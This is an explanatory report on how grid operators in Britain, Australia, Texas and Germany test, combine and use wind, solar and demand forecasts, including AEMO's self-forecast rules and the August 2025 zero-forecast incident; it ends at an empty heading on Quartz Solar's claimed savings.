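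The score should leave out curtailed hours and faulty measurements, which the supplier can't control. It should also reflect the errors that cost the system operator most. Möhrlen and Zack consider large errors more important than the average error for balancing a grid. A bonus based on RMSE would penalise large errors more heavily than one based on MAE.

In November 2025, NESO planned to complete a trial of at least one outside forecast supplier within a year, partly to check its own forecasts. NESO can't easily tell from its past scores whether its forecasts are improving, because some years' weather is harder to predict and the grid keeps changing. An outside supplier forecasting the same days would face the same weather and grid, which would make the comparison fairer.

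## When may a wind or solar farm's own forecast replace the operator's?

Large wind and solar farms in eastern Australia can send AEMO their own forecasts for the next five minutes. If a farm's forecasts have recently been at least as accurate as AEMO's, the dispatch software uses them instead. AEMO tests each farm separately. The test did not prevent a failure on 19 August 2025, when a software update at one forecasting company set the forecasts of 34 wind and solar units to zero, and grid frequency rose above its normal range for 19 minutes.

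### How a self-forecast reaches the dispatch software

The scheme began in 2018 as a trial by forecasting companies, farm owners, AEMO and the Australian Renewable Energy Agency (ARENA, a government funding body). They started with the five-minute forecast, which was still the only kind AEMO accepted in 2023. AEMO's own systems, AWEFS for wind and ASEFS for solar, supplied the forecasts for the hours and days ahead.

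A self-forecast is a farm's estimate of the output, in megawatts, that it could reach at the end of the next five-minute dispatch interval. According to AEMO's *Participant Forecasting FAQ* (2023), the estimate must allow for the farm's own technical limits but ignore any limit that AEMO imposes through dispatch. If the wind would support 80 MW, but a fault at the farm limits output to 70 MW and grid congestion limits it to 50 MW, the correct self-forecast is 70 MW. The dispatch software then applies the 50 MW limit. Like AEMO's own forecasts, a self-forecast excludes the owner's commercial plans, which belong in the farm's bid.

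An owner can hire a forecasting company, or vendor, to send the forecasts. Each forecast has to reach AEMO at least 10 seconds before the interval starts. AEMO originally required 70 seconds, but had cut this to 15 by January 2022 and reduced it to 10 in 2023. Because the forecast is for the end of the five-minute interval, the original rule meant forecasting at least 370 seconds ahead, and the 10-second rule means at least 310. This 16% cut should help most when wind or cloud is changing quickly.

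A farm can send several forecasts for the same interval, each with a priority number. The software uses the latest forecast with the highest number, ignoring any that AEMO or the sender has suppressed. An owner could hire a second vendor as a backup and give that vendor's forecasts a lower number. If no usable self-forecast arrives, the software uses AEMO's.

This fallback makes a missing forecast fairly harmless. For example, a vendor's password expires after 90 days, and AEMO's system sends no automatic reminder. If the vendor forgets to renew it, the system rejects the vendor's forecasts and dispatch continues on AEMO's own. A wrong forecast that arrives on time is more dangerous because it doesn't trigger the fallback. A backup vendor wouldn't help, since the software would still use the wrong forecast with the higher number.

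### The qualifying test and the weekly test

AEMO's *Semi-Scheduled Generation Dispatch Self-Forecast* (2023) sets out how a forecast qualifies. ("Semi-scheduled" is AEMO's category for most large wind and solar farms.) Under the version that took effect in August 2023, AEMO first collects a new self-forecast for at least eight full weeks without using it. It then makes three checks:

1. A forecast must have arrived on time in at least 95% of the five-minute intervals. Eight weeks at a wind farm contain 16,128 intervals, so the farm can miss no more than 806. For solar farms, AEMO counts only the intervals from 04:05 to 21:00, because easy night-time forecasts would distort the result.
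2. At least 60% of the intervals must be suitable for scoring.
3. The self-forecast must do at least as well as AEMO's forecast on both MAE and RMSE.

If the forecast fails any check, AEMO repeats the process a week later and adds the new week's data, up to 16 weeks.

AEMO normally scores a forecast against the farm's metered output at the end of the interval. That doesn't work when the farm is curtailed, so AEMO uses Possible Power, a live signal of the farm's own estimate of what it could produce. If the farm sends no signal, or a bad one, AEMO leaves the interval out of the score.

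The pass rule is:

MAE of self-forecast ≤ MAE of AEMO's forecast, and RMSE of self-forecast ≤ RMSE of AEMO's forecast

Here are two possible self-forecasts for one farm, shortened to four intervals:

| | AEMO's forecast | Self-forecast A | Self-forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses (MW) | 3, 5, 4, 4 | 2, 4, 3, 5 | 1, 1, 1, 9 |
| MAE (MW) | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| RMSE (MW) | 4.1 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| Result | | Pass | Fail |

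Self-forecast B has the lowest average error of the three, but its single 9 MW miss raises its RMSE above AEMO's. Requiring a self-forecast to beat AEMO's on both measures excludes one that is usually excellent but occasionally far off, but only if the large misses happen during the test.

Once a forecast qualifies, AEMO retests it every week over three windows: the last week, the last four weeks and the last eight. The forecast stays in use if it passes on both measures in any one window. AEMO uses the short window to reward recent improvements to a model, and the longer ones to cover more kinds of weather.

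This rule is lenient. A self-forecast no better than AEMO's has three chances each week to look better by luck, although the chances aren't independent because the windows overlap. A forecast that has recently got worse can also stay in use for several weeks because of its earlier results.

If no window has enough suitable intervals to score a forecast, the forecast keeps its current status, whether in use or suppressed. A farm that is on a congested part of the grid and has no Possible Power signal could therefore have an unscored forecast used in dispatch for months.

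AEMO, the owner and the vendor can all suppress a self-forecast:

| Who suppresses it | Reason | How it returns |
|---|---|---|
| AEMO, after the weekly test | It failed in all three windows | It passes in one window at a later weekly test |
| AEMO's control room | A gross error is causing, or could cause, a security or market problem | It passes at a later weekly test |
| The owner or vendor | They doubt its accuracy | They send the next forecast without the suppression flag |

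AEMO's suppression of a forecast overrides any choice by the owner or vendor, and its control room may act without contacting the owner first. AEMO prefers vendors to flag doubtful forecasts rather than stop sending them, so that it can see whether the vendor's system is still working. Because AEMO does not score flagged forecasts, a vendor can withdraw its forecasts in weather that its model handles badly without affecting its score, as long as it still meets the 60% requirement. This arrangement is sensible for the grid because AEMO's forecast takes over when the vendor is least confident.

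The self-forecasts in use have had smaller errors than AEMO's, partly because AEMO removes the ones that do worse. A typical farm therefore might not beat AEMO if every farm had to forecast for itself.

### What forecast errors cost a farm

When a farm produces more or less than its target, other plant has to make up the difference. AEMO buys a service called regulation for this, in which generators and batteries adjust their output every few seconds. Until June 2025 it recovered much of the cost through "causer pays" charges. AEMO measured how far each farm deviated from the path to its target, and whether this pushed frequency towards 50 Hz or away from it. The results over four weeks set the farm's share of the cost for a later period. A better forecast made the target more realistic, which reduced the deviation and usually the charge.

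Frequency performance payments replaced that system in June 2025, under a rule that took six years to develop, according to WattClarity, an Australian electricity market analysis site. AEMO now calculates the amounts separately for each five-minute interval, and it now pays farms whose deviations help frequency as well as charging those whose deviations harm it.

Suppose a farm forecasts 60 MW and produces 55 MW. The farm pays if frequency is low, because the missing 5 MW lowers it further, and receives money if frequency is high, because the shortfall helps bring it down. At an imaginary rate of $10 per megawatt, the farm loses or gains $50. These amounts would cancel over time if frequency were equally likely to be high or low when the farm fell short. But when the wind drops unexpectedly, many farms fall short together, which lowers the frequency. If frequency is low in 60% of the farm's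 shortfalls, the average cost is 0.6 × $50 − 0.4 × $50 = $10 per shortfall.

By the same arithmetic, a farm could gain from a biased forecast. An owner who expects low frequency could forecast 55 MW, produce 60 MW and be paid for the extra 5 MW if frequency is low. An owner who guessed the direction correctly 60% of the time would average $10 per interval at the imaginary rate. The extra power would help the grid little, because an honest forecast would have let the dispatch software plan for it. A constant bias would earn nothing on average if high and low frequency were equally common.

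AEMO's rules forbid a self-forecast that reflects the owner's "market intentions", which arguably covers this practice. But the accuracy tests would often miss it because MAE and RMSE ignore the direction of an error. The more accurate a farm's honest forecast is, the more the owner can bias it and still pass. Suppose AEMO's forecast for a farm is always 4 MW too high or too low, and an honest self-forecast is 2 MW too high or too low, equally often. If the owner lowers every forecast by 2 MW, half the forecasts become exact and half are 4 MW too low. The MAE is still 2 MW and the RMSE rises from 2 to 2.8 MW, both well below AEMO's 4 MW, so the biased forecast passes easily.

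When AEMO limits a farm's output, the owner supplies both the forecast and the Possible Power signal used to score it, so an error or bias in both could go unnoticed.

None of this shows that owners bias their forecasts. An analyst on WattClarity suspected that "perverse incentives in self-forecasting" might have contributed to one episode of large errors, but had not examined it in detail. If a farm's errors changed direction with the grid frequency, that would be good evidence of bias, because errors caused by weather alone should follow frequency much less closely.

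### Thirty-four forecasts of zero

At 11:45 on 19 August 2025, AEMO began receiving forecasts of 0 MW for 34 wind and solar units. AEMO attributed the error to a software update at a single vendor in its declaration of a scheduling error, quoted in *AEMO declares Scheduling Error* (McArdle, 2025). The error affected almost a fifth of Australia's semi-scheduled units, which numbered 188 in May 2025 according to McArdle's *Across 188 Semi-Scheduled DUIDs*.

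The dispatch software gave the farms targets of zero and scheduled other generators to replace them. But the weather hadn't changed, and many of the farms kept producing almost as much as before. A farm has to stay at or below its target only when the software also issues a cap, which it does when it sets the target below the farm's forecast. Here the forecasts were wrongly zero too, so no cap applied, and the grid ended up with too much power.

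AEMO's declaration puts the surplus at about 1,550 MW, or 46 MW per affected unit. AEMO's frequency report for the quarter, quoted in WattClarity's *AEMO frequency monitoring report provides some details of frequency event* (2025), says the total error reached about 1,700 MW at one point. The two figures are compatible if the larger was a brief peak.

At 11:52, frequency rose above 50.15 Hz, the upper limit of its normal band. It peaked at 50.21 Hz at 12:06 and returned to the band after 1,139 seconds (about 19 minutes). The excursion was small but unusually long. No other event that quarter kept the mainland's frequency outside the band for more than five minutes without an identified equipment failure or similar cause.

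AEMO responded by buying more "lower" regulation, which reduces generation when frequency is high. Generators and batteries that respond automatically to high frequency must also have absorbed part of the surplus. McArdle notes that some might be able to claim compensation, because they gave up generation at attractive prices.

The vendor found the error and suppressed all its self-forecasts. AEMO's software then automatically switched to the AWEFS and ASEFS forecasts. According to the declaration, the error ended at 12:15, half an hour after it began. AEMO normally deals only with farm owners and leaves them to coordinate with their vendors, but here the vendor could correct the problem for every affected farm at once.

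### Why the accuracy tests did not prevent it

The weekly test looks back at past forecasts, so it could not have stopped an error that lasted half an hour. It might not even have kept the faulty forecasts out the following week. Take a wind farm producing 46 MW with six false forecasts of zero. Assume that its self-forecast otherwise has an MAE of 2.0 MW and an RMSE of 3.0 MW, compared with 2.4 and 3.5 MW for AEMO's forecast:

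| Window including the error | MAE of self-forecast (MW) | RMSE of self-forecast (MW) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 2.1 | 3.9 | Fail |
| Four weeks | 2.0 | 3.3 | Pass |
| Eight weeks | 2.0 | 3.1 | Pass |

Six errors of 46 MW are enough to fail the one-week RMSE test, but they have little effect on the result over a longer window that contains thousands of good forecasts. The forecast needs to pass only one of the tests, so it would qualify to return at the next weekly assessment.

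AEMO also scores each farm separately, while the danger came from many farms being wrong in the same direction. Ordinary errors partly cancel. According to McArdle, at 16:15 on 26 May 2025, 36 wind farms fell short of their targets by a total of 145 MW and 36 others exceeded theirs by 202 MW, leaving a net surplus of 57 MW, excluding three wind farms with large deviations. On 19 August the errors had a common cause, so they added up. Even if each of the 34 forecasts had an excellent record, AEMO could not have used those records to predict what the vendor's next software update would do.

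The rules for individual values didn't help either. A self-forecast can be anything from zero up to the farm's maximum capacity, so a forecast of zero is valid. The forecasts also don't include any indication of data quality. AEMO's main protection during the event was therefore the control room's monitoring for gross errors.

An automatic check could compare each self-forecast with AEMO's own forecast and the farm's current output. But checking one farm at a time might reject some of the most useful self-forecasts. For example, a farm whose transformer is about to be switched off may correctly forecast zero while AEMO's system still forecasts 46 MW. A check for sudden falls at many farms with the same vendor would avoid most of these false alarms. AEMO already knows which farms share a vendor, because owners must tell it when they change vendors.

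### What changed afterwards

AEMO kept the affected farms on its own forecasts until it was satisfied that the extra risk had passed. This was stricter than the written procedure, which lets a forecast suppressed for a gross error return as soon as it passes a weekly test. The vendor changed how it releases software updates and planned further process improvements.

AEMO describes the event as "a system-level failure beyond AEMO's control". The software update was beyond its control, but AEMO decides which forecasts its dispatch software accepts, and its control room can suppress them. AEMO also pointed out that no standard specifies how well frequency must be maintained in such an event. It has proposed that the Reliability Panel, which sets such standards for the Australian market, consider creating one.

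Smaller forecast errors are a problem even when no vendor's system fails. AEMO's *2026 General Power System Risk Review Report* (2026) warns that combined errors across many wind and solar farms often push frequency close to the edge of its normal band, and sometimes beyond it. Batteries can stop the drift but can't fully restore frequency to 50 Hz, and in doing so they may use up capacity that the grid would need if a large generator failed at the same moment. AEMO is considering changing how much frequency regulation it buys. For cyber security, the review also suggests mapping which companies depend on which technology vendors and strengthening vendors' contracts. These measures would suit forecasting vendors too.

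## How do operators combine forecasts that disagree?

A system operator that relies on one forecast supplier is exposed to all of that supplier's mistakes. Buying from several reduces the risk, but the control room then has different forecasts for the same hour. It can blend them into a weighted average or choose one to act on. German transmission operators blend their forecasts, while staff at ERCOT, the Texas system operator, choose one.

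### When averaging helps

Averaging works best when forecasts err in opposite directions. If wind output turns out to be 10 GW, forecasts of 9.4 and 10.8 GW average to 10.1 GW, which is closer to the actual output than either forecast. If both forecasts are too high, at 10.4 and 10.8 GW, their average of 10.6 GW is less accurate than the 10.4 GW forecast.

The modern theory dates from 1969, when Bates and Granger combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers. Their paper, reprinted as *The Combination of Forecasts* (2010), found that the combined set could have a lower mean squared error than either original set.

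Suppose vendors A and B both forecast wind output without bias, so that their errors average zero. The standard deviation of the errors (their typical size) is σA for vendor A and σB for vendor B. The correlation ρ is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move in step. With a weight w on vendor A's forecast:

error variance of blend = w²σA² + (1 − w)²σB² + 2w(1 − w)ρσAσB

Let the standard deviations be 500 MW for A and 600 MW for B. With equal weights and a correlation of 0.2, the variance is:

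62,500 + 90,000 + 30,000 = 182,500

The square root is about 427 MW, so the blend's error is smaller than A's 500 MW even though half of the blend comes from the worse forecast. If the correlation is 0.9, the last term rises to 135,000 and the blend's error to about 536 MW, so the control room would do better to use A alone. For these two vendors, the equal blend is worse than A alone when the correlation is above 0.65.

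The weight on A that gives the smallest error is:

w = (σB² − ρσAσB) ÷ (σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB)

| Correlation | A alone (MW) | Equal blend (MW) | Best weight on A | Error with best weight (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 500 | 427 | 61% | 420 |
| 0.9 | 500 | 536 | 129% | 494 |

A weight of 129% on A means a weight of −29% on B, so when B's forecast is higher than A's, the blend is lower than both. That is mathematically correct but hard to defend to a dispatcher, and it gains only 6 MW.

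*Combining Forecasts* (2020), a review of the evidence, finds that the errors of different forecasts are almost always positively correlated, and often highly so. It recommends combining forecasts that use different data and methods.

### Choosing the weights

Equal weights require no past data. Weights based on recent accuracy are usually proportional to 1 ÷ (mean squared error) for each vendor, which would give A 59% and B 41%. This method ignores the correlation between the vendors' errors, so there is less to estimate.

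Weights can also depend on the weather, since one vendor might be better in Atlantic storms and another on calm, foggy days. But sorting past forecasts by weather type leaves little data for each type, so three months divided among six types gives only about 15 days each.

A learned combination trains another model to weight the forecasts. *A Hybrid Strategy for Aggregated Probabilistic Forecasting and Energy Trading in HEFTCom2024* (Pu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes one that came fourth in the forecasting part of an international competition. The task was to forecast the next day's output from the Hornsea 1 offshore wind farm and from solar panels in eastern England. For wind, the team trained one set of boosted trees on German weather forecasts, another on American ones, and a third model to combine their outputs. The German data had 36 grid points around the wind farm and the American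 data had 9, and the team expected a combination to draw on the strengths of both. Because the two sets of trees were separate, one could still produce a forecast if the other's weather data failed to arrive.

Some learned methods for combining forecasts are relatively simple. *Horizon-specific Expert Fusion for Photovoltaic Power Forecasting* (2026) combines eight solar predictors to forecast the next four hours, using weights that don't change with the weather.

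*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 50 years of research and finds that simple averages often do better than more elaborate weighting schemes. Economists call this the "forecast combination puzzle". The usual explanation is that the best weights have to be estimated from limited data.

For the two vendors above, at a correlation of 0.2, perfect weights reduce the blend's error by only 7 MW compared with equal weights. But if vendor A has a lucky month and the control room gives it a weight of 90%, the error rises to 466 MW, 39 MW more than with equal weights. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes how estimated weights can be further from the true best weights than equal weights are. Weights can also go out of date when a vendor changes its model.

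A single faulty forecast can badly distort an average. If two vendors forecast 9.0 and 9.4 GW and a third sends zero, as one vendor did for 34 Australian wind and solar units in August 2025, the average falls to 6.1 GW, while the median is still 9.0 GW. With only two vendors, the median equals the average, so it offers no protection.

### When vendors share a weather model

A wind power forecast can be wrong because of the weather forecast or because of the conversion to power. Different vendors convert weather to power differently, but if they all start from the same weather model, averaging their forecasts can't remove that model's errors.

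Suppose the weather error has a standard deviation of 450 MW and each vendor's conversion adds an independent error of 200 MW. A single vendor's error is then √(450² + 200²), or 492 MW:

| Vendors in the average | Error if they share a weather model (MW) | Error if their weather errors are independent (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 492 | 492 |
| 2 | 472 | 348 |
| 3 | 465 | 284 |
| 10 | 454 | 156 |

In the middle column, a tenth vendor helps very little because the error cannot fall below 450 MW. The last column is too optimistic for real vendors because even separate weather models use many of the same observations.

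Vendors that share a weather model also tend to agree. In this example, two such vendors typically differ by only 283 MW. If the shared model predicts that a front will arrive two hours too early, both might overforecast wind by about 4 GW and still be within 300 MW of each other. A dispatcher who took their agreement as confirmation would be counting evidence from the same weather model twice.

Vendors can also rely on the same power-station data. ERCOT's forecast vendors use its registration details, live readings and outage reports for each wind farm. If ice stops half a farm's turbines and the owner doesn't report it, every vendor will probably overestimate the farm's output. ERCOT's severe-weather procedure addresses this problem by having staff check the number of working turbines, the outage reports and the wind speed. Staff may then ask an engineer to correct the forecast.

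The procedure includes a chart from December 2015, when turbines were freezing. Seven forecasts issued an hour apart all stayed well above actual output, which shows that successive forecasts can agree because they repeat the same mistake. ERCOT had only one wind vendor then, so the chart doesn't show several vendors being wrong together.

### ERCOT chooses one forecast

ERCOT began central wind forecasting in 2009 and hired a second wind vendor in 2017, according to ERCOT manager Nitika Mago (*Wind and Solar Forecasting Practices at ERCOT*, 2021). Since 2018, control-room staff have been able to choose which vendor's forecast is "active". ERCOT uses more than one vendor because some may be better at short horizons and others at long ones, and because together they provide "checks and balances" (Reuters Events, *Texas wind set for real-time forecast boost in move to faster dispatch*).

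By July 2022 ERCOT was receiving wind and solar forecasts from three vendors, according to ESIG's *Wind and Solar Power Forecast Management* (2022). Under the procedure that took effect in December 2025, staff choose between two forecasts for wind and two for solar (ERCOT 2025). The selected forecasts go to the companies that schedule the wind and solar farms, and into ERCOT's software.

The Reliability Risk Desk, a control-room position created in 2017, makes the choice. For wind, its staff consider switching if the other vendor has been more accurate and the active forecast has been too high by:

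- more than 2,000 MW for at least three hours, or
- more than 3,000 MW for at least one hour.

Operators can also switch forecasts because of a reliability concern. For solar, they can switch when the error is large enough to threaten reliability, with no set threshold in megawatts. In either case, staff record how both forecasts performed and tell the shift supervisor.

Under the procedure, operators should avoid switching repeatedly for small gains in accuracy, or "chasing the forecast". The high thresholds help prevent this, since an error of 2,000 MW for three hours is less likely to be due to chance than a single poor hour. But they apply only to forecasts that are too high. This makes sense for reliability, because a shortfall in wind power can leave Texas short of electricity, but it also means that a vendor whose forecasts are slightly too low will rarely be replaced.

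In 2021, ERCOT partly offset this by tying both wind vendors' pay to their accuracy, especially in hours when wind output fell by more than 2,000 MW and in other hours with a high risk of shortage.

Mago also reported that market rules required the control room to explain choosing a forecast far from the average of those available. The average therefore serves as a check, even though ERCOT doesn't dispatch on it. ERCOT planned to add a weighted blend as an option, but the 2025 procedure still describes a choice between two vendors' forecasts.

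ERCOT publishes each model's hourly forecast and marks the selected one with an "In Use Flag", according to a January 2025 notice. Outsiders could therefore measure how closely the models' errors are correlated, and whether staff would have done better with a simple average of the forecasts.

### German operators blend, and NESO adds suppliers

TenneT, one of Germany's four transmission system operators, explained its method at a 2013 workshop (Gesino 2013, *RES forecasting from a TSO perspective*). Outside companies supplied the forecasts and TenneT set the weights:

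combined forecast = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃

Here each P is one company's forecast. TenneT based the weights on past performance, the weather conditions and the accuracy of the underlying weather models. Its published day-ahead wind forecast, made at 8 a.m., still combines several forecasts, according to TenneT's *Electricity market*.

The best evidence on how much blending helps a German operator comes from *Analyzation and optimization of different wind power infeed combination forecasts* (Schröter, Richter and Wolter, 2019), which used a transmission operator's 2018 data and forecasts from three vendors. The operator was already blending the forecasts by linear regression, using the weights that would have best fitted past output. Schröter and colleagues tried six other methods, including genetic algorithms and neural networks.

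Schröter and colleagues' preferred method had an RMSE 4.18% lower than the best single vendor's, but only 0.52% lower than the operator's existing blend. This implies that the existing blend's RMSE was already about 3.7% lower than the best vendor's, so most of the gain came from blending forecasts rather than from the new method. The new method also lowered the highest RMSE by 2.42%, which may matter more to a control room. They didn't report results for a simple average, so it's unclear whether the operator's regression beat equal weights.

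They also tested how often to change the weights. The simpler methods worked best when the weights were fitted to three months of data and then kept for three months. Changing them every day made the forecasts worse. Their preferred method did adjust daily, but it combined the results of five blends according to the past month's accuracy instead of following the vendors' latest scores.

German operators also share suppliers. Fraunhofer IEE's *Energy forecasts* carries endorsements from TenneT, 50Hertz and Amprion, three of the country's four transmission system operators. A flaw in Fraunhofer's forecast could therefore affect most of the country, although other vendors' forecasts would reduce its effect. Amprion, for example, hired the weather company UBIMET to forecast wind from 2021 after a comparison with several competitors.

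NESO, by contrast, used to rely on in-house forecasts and a single weather supplier. This kept costs down but left it without an independent forecast in daily operation, although it occasionally compared its forecasts with outside ones.

NESO has since started to use more weather sources. In its planned vendor trial, it also intends to explore whether combining an outside forecast with its own would improve accuracy. It expects an improvement, partly because vendors use several weather models.

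How much NESO gains from blending in a vendor's forecast will depend on which vendor it picks. A vendor that relies on the Met Office and ECMWF, as NESO's newer forecasts do, would make many of the same errors as NESO. One that also uses German or American weather models might be slightly less accurate alone but still improve the blend more. A trial that ranks vendors only by their own accuracy would not measure that improvement.

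### Does a wide spread mean a large error?

It is natural to assume that a forecast is less reliable when vendors disagree. One common way of combining probabilistic forecasts builds this in. It averages the vendors' probabilities for each outcome, which gives:

variance of blend = average of the vendors' variances + variance between their middle forecasts

Suppose vendors A and B each give their forecast a standard deviation of 0.5 GW. If both forecast 10 GW, the blend's standard deviation is also 0.5 GW. If A forecasts 9 GW and B forecasts 11 GW, it rises to √(0.25 + 1), or about 1.1 GW.

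Wang and colleagues explain that averaging the probabilities in different vendors' forecasts tends to make the combined range too wide if each vendor's range is already reliable. If the vendors are overconfident and usually agree, the combined range can still be too narrow.

The gap between two forecasts may not help predict the error of their average. If two vendors are equally accurate and their errors follow a bell curve of about the same width every day, the gap is statistically unrelated to that error. The gap predicts the error only if some weather makes both larger at once. This often happens, for example when the timing of a front is uncertain, but a system operator has to measure how strong the link is on its own grid.

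*Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting with Tree-Based Machine Learning and Weather Ensembles* (2026) sensibly gives a learned model both the average and the standard deviation of several weather providers' forecasts, so the model can learn from past data how much their disagreement matters.

Control rooms have been slower to use the spread between forecasts. In June 2023 ERCOT was receiving forecast ranges based on the spread of weather models, but had yet to use them "in a meaningful way" (Mago 2023, *Usage of Probabilistic Wind and Solar Forecasts at ERCOT*). Each weekday, ERCOT now publishes a rating of how far conditions two days ahead might differ from the forecast. For peak hours on 23 July 2026, the *Forecast Variability Report* (ERCOT 2026) rated the possible error as low for demand and medium for wind and solar, where medium means 1,500–3,000 MW. Comparing a year of these ratings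 with actual errors would show whether they are accurate.

### What staff can do about it

Suppose three vendors forecast 6, 7 and 11 GW of wind for tomorrow evening. The control room could plan for the average of 8 GW, and general evidence on forecast accuracy supports doing so. But if the vendors disagree about whether a front will arrive before the evening peak, 8 GW may be the least likely result, so it helps to find out why the forecasts differ before averaging them. ERCOT has a meteorologist who watches the weather models for periods of unusual uncertainty and recommends actions to the control room.

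Choosing the vendor that was right last time has the least support. In the earlier example, the errors of vendors A and B have standard deviations of 500 and 600 MW and a correlation of 0.2. If those errors are normally distributed and unrelated from one day to the next, the worse vendor will be closer on about 44% of days. A control room that always followed the previous day's winner would have a typical error of about 546 MW, compared with 500 MW for always using A and 427 MW for averaging the two equally. Switching makes more sense after a large, persistent error, which could mean a broken data feed.

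Planning for the lowest forecast, 6 GW, is attractive because a shortage costs far more than a surplus. *Value-Oriented Forecast Combinations for Unit Commitment* (2025) blends forecasts using weights chosen to reduce the cost of scheduling power stations. It assumes that each megawatt-hour of demand cut off costs $25,000 and each megawatt-hour of wind wasted costs $50. With costs like these, scheduling with a deliberately low forecast can cost less than scheduling with the most accurate one, provided the forecast is only a little low.

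The probability that output will exceed the lowest forecast changes with the number of vendors. If vendors' forecasts scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 300 MW, the lowest of three will typically be about 250 MW below that average, and the lowest of ten about 460 MW below. Adding vendors would therefore make a plan based on the lowest forecast more cautious, even if the weather were no more uncertain. A tested low-percentile forecast avoids this problem. ERCOT receives low-percentile wind and solar forecasts, which output should exceed 80% of the time.

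The control room could also plan for 8 GW of wind and buy 2 GW of reserve. This covers the same shortfall as planning for 6 GW, but some of the extra plant may have to run only if wind output falls short.

ERCOT uses a single active forecast with a safety margin. Its staff check whether scheduled generation would still meet demand over the next six hours if demand were higher than forecast and wind and solar output were lower. They use small margins when they expect ordinary errors and larger ones when conditions look volatile. ERCOT added solar forecasts to this procedure in January (ERCOT, 2026).

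Suppose ERCOT has scheduled 66 GW to meet a forecast demand of 60 GW. With margins of 1.5 GW for demand and 3 GW for wind and solar, it has 1.5 GW to spare. If staff raise the margins to 3 and 5 GW, it is 2 GW short. When a shortfall is four to six hours away, staff contact wind farms whose plans look wrong and consider switching to another demand forecast. If the shortfall remains one to three hours ahead and imports can't cover it, they check that their margins are reasonable, and may then warn the market or order more power stations to start.

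## Does a more accurate forecast lead to better operation?

A more accurate forecast often leads to better operation, but the benefit can be much smaller than the accuracy scores suggest. An average error doesn't show how much individual errors cost, or whether the grid had spare capacity when they happened. NESO and Open Climate Fix have published figures of £30 million and £40 million a year for the savings from Quartz Solar, but these are estimates rather than measurements.

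### The same average error with different risks

Suppose forecast A misses by 200 MW in every half-hour, while forecast B is perfect in 90% of half-hours and misses by 2,000 MW in the rest. Both have an MAE of 200 MW, but the RMSE is 200 MW for A and 632 MW for B.

With 1,000 MW of reserve, forecast A never leaves the system short. Forecast B leaves it 1,000 MW short whenever a large miss is in the dangerous direction. If half of the large misses are in that direction, the system is short in 5% of half-hours, about 876 times a year. With 100 MW of reserve, forecast A would leave the system short ten times as often as forecast B, though by only 100 MW each time. Which forecast is better therefore depends on how much reserve the control room has.

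A badly chosen score can hide the difference. National Grid's *Electricity System Operator Forward Plan* (2018) proposed counting how many day-ahead demand forecasts had errors within a target, which ranged from 342 to 1,110 MW. With four forecasts a day, a 30-day month had 120 forecasts, and 65 passes were enough for the top rating. Forecast B would have passed about 108 times and earned that rating despite 12 misses of 2,000 MW.

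The top rating was also easy to reach. Each target was 5% below the past average error, and National Grid assumed an even chance of meeting it. But if errors follow a bell curve, more than half are smaller than the average, so a forecast that had not improved would meet its target about 55% of the time, or 66 times out of 120.

NESO's current regulated measures use the average error of its day-ahead demand and wind forecasts. In its draft strategy, NESO concedes that changes in these averages "do not directly reflect impact on other measures of NESO's performance". It wants future measures to cover cost, reliability and value to customers. The current measures also exclude within-day forecasts, which NESO says affect balancing costs, security of supply and skip rates (how often the control room passes over a cheaper plant for a more expensive one).

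### When a shortage costs more than a surplus

Suppose each megawatt short costs £90 and each megawatt spare costs £10. The middle forecast of net demand is 23 GW, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 GW. Adding one more megawatt to the plan saves £90 if demand turns out higher than planned, and wastes £10 if it doesn't. If P is the probability that demand stays within the plan, the two balance when:

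90 × (1 − P) = 10 × P, so P = 0.9

The control room should plan on the 90th percentile, about 24.3 GW. For a forecast of wind or solar output, the equivalent is the 10th percentile, because low output causes the shortage.

| What the control room plans on | Standard deviation of errors | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Middle forecast | 1 GW | £39,900 |
| Middle forecast | 0.5 GW | £19,900 |
| 90th percentile | 1 GW | £17,500 |

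In this example, using the existing forecast properly saves more than halving its error.

The unequal penalty used to train PVNet's percentiles is called pinball loss. For the 90th percentile, the penalty is 0.9 for each megawatt the forecast is too low and 0.1 for each megawatt it is too high, the same nine-to-one ratio as the costs above. Because the ratios match, the forecast with the lowest pinball loss is also the cheapest to plan on. Pinball loss measures the accuracy of only one chosen percentile, not the rest of the range.

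*Value-oriented forecast reconciliation for renewables in electricity markets* (2025) describes this approach for deciding how much power a wind farm should offer. Earlier researchers chose the percentile from the long-term average of the two penalties. The penalties change from hour to hour, so a fixed percentile will be too low in some hours and too high in others.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers the whole range:

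CRPS = 2 × average pinball loss over all percentiles

This is equivalent to the ensemble formula given earlier, and for a single-number forecast it equals the absolute error. A forecast gets a better CRPS when its range is narrow and in the right place, but the score gives every percentile equal weight. Britain's reserve models are meant to cover 99.7% of half-hours, and the extreme percentiles they depend on barely affect the score. A developer could improve the middle of a forecast's range, make the extremes worse and still get a better CRPS.

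### Ramps at the wrong time

Suppose a bank of cloud cuts solar output by 2 GW for an hour. One forecast predicts the dip but places it an hour early, and another predicts no dip at all:

| Hour | Actual output (GW) | Forecast with a dip (GW) | Flat forecast (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 12:00 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 13:00 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 14:00 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| **MAE** | | **1.0** | **0.5** |
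| **RMSE** | | **1.4** | **1.0** |

The forecast with the dip is wrong twice, once when the predicted dip fails to appear and again when the actual dip comes. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. The flat forecast scores better on both measures, but a dispatcher would probably prefer the one with the dip, because knowing that output might fall by 2 GW around midday, they could keep fast-starting plant ready for a couple of hours.

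A fairer test would score the size of the largest change separately from its timing. The first forecast would then get the size right and the timing wrong by an hour, while the flat forecast would miss the event. The test would also need to penalise false alarms, or a developer could score well by forecasting a dip every day.

Scoring solar, wind and demand forecasts separately can also hide the combined ramp that the control room has to manage. If solar output falls by 3 GW while demand rises by 2 GW, other plant has to supply an extra 5 GW. NESO wants to forecast such ramps by combining all three, because the same change in weather or prices can move them together.

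### The savings claimed for Quartz Solar

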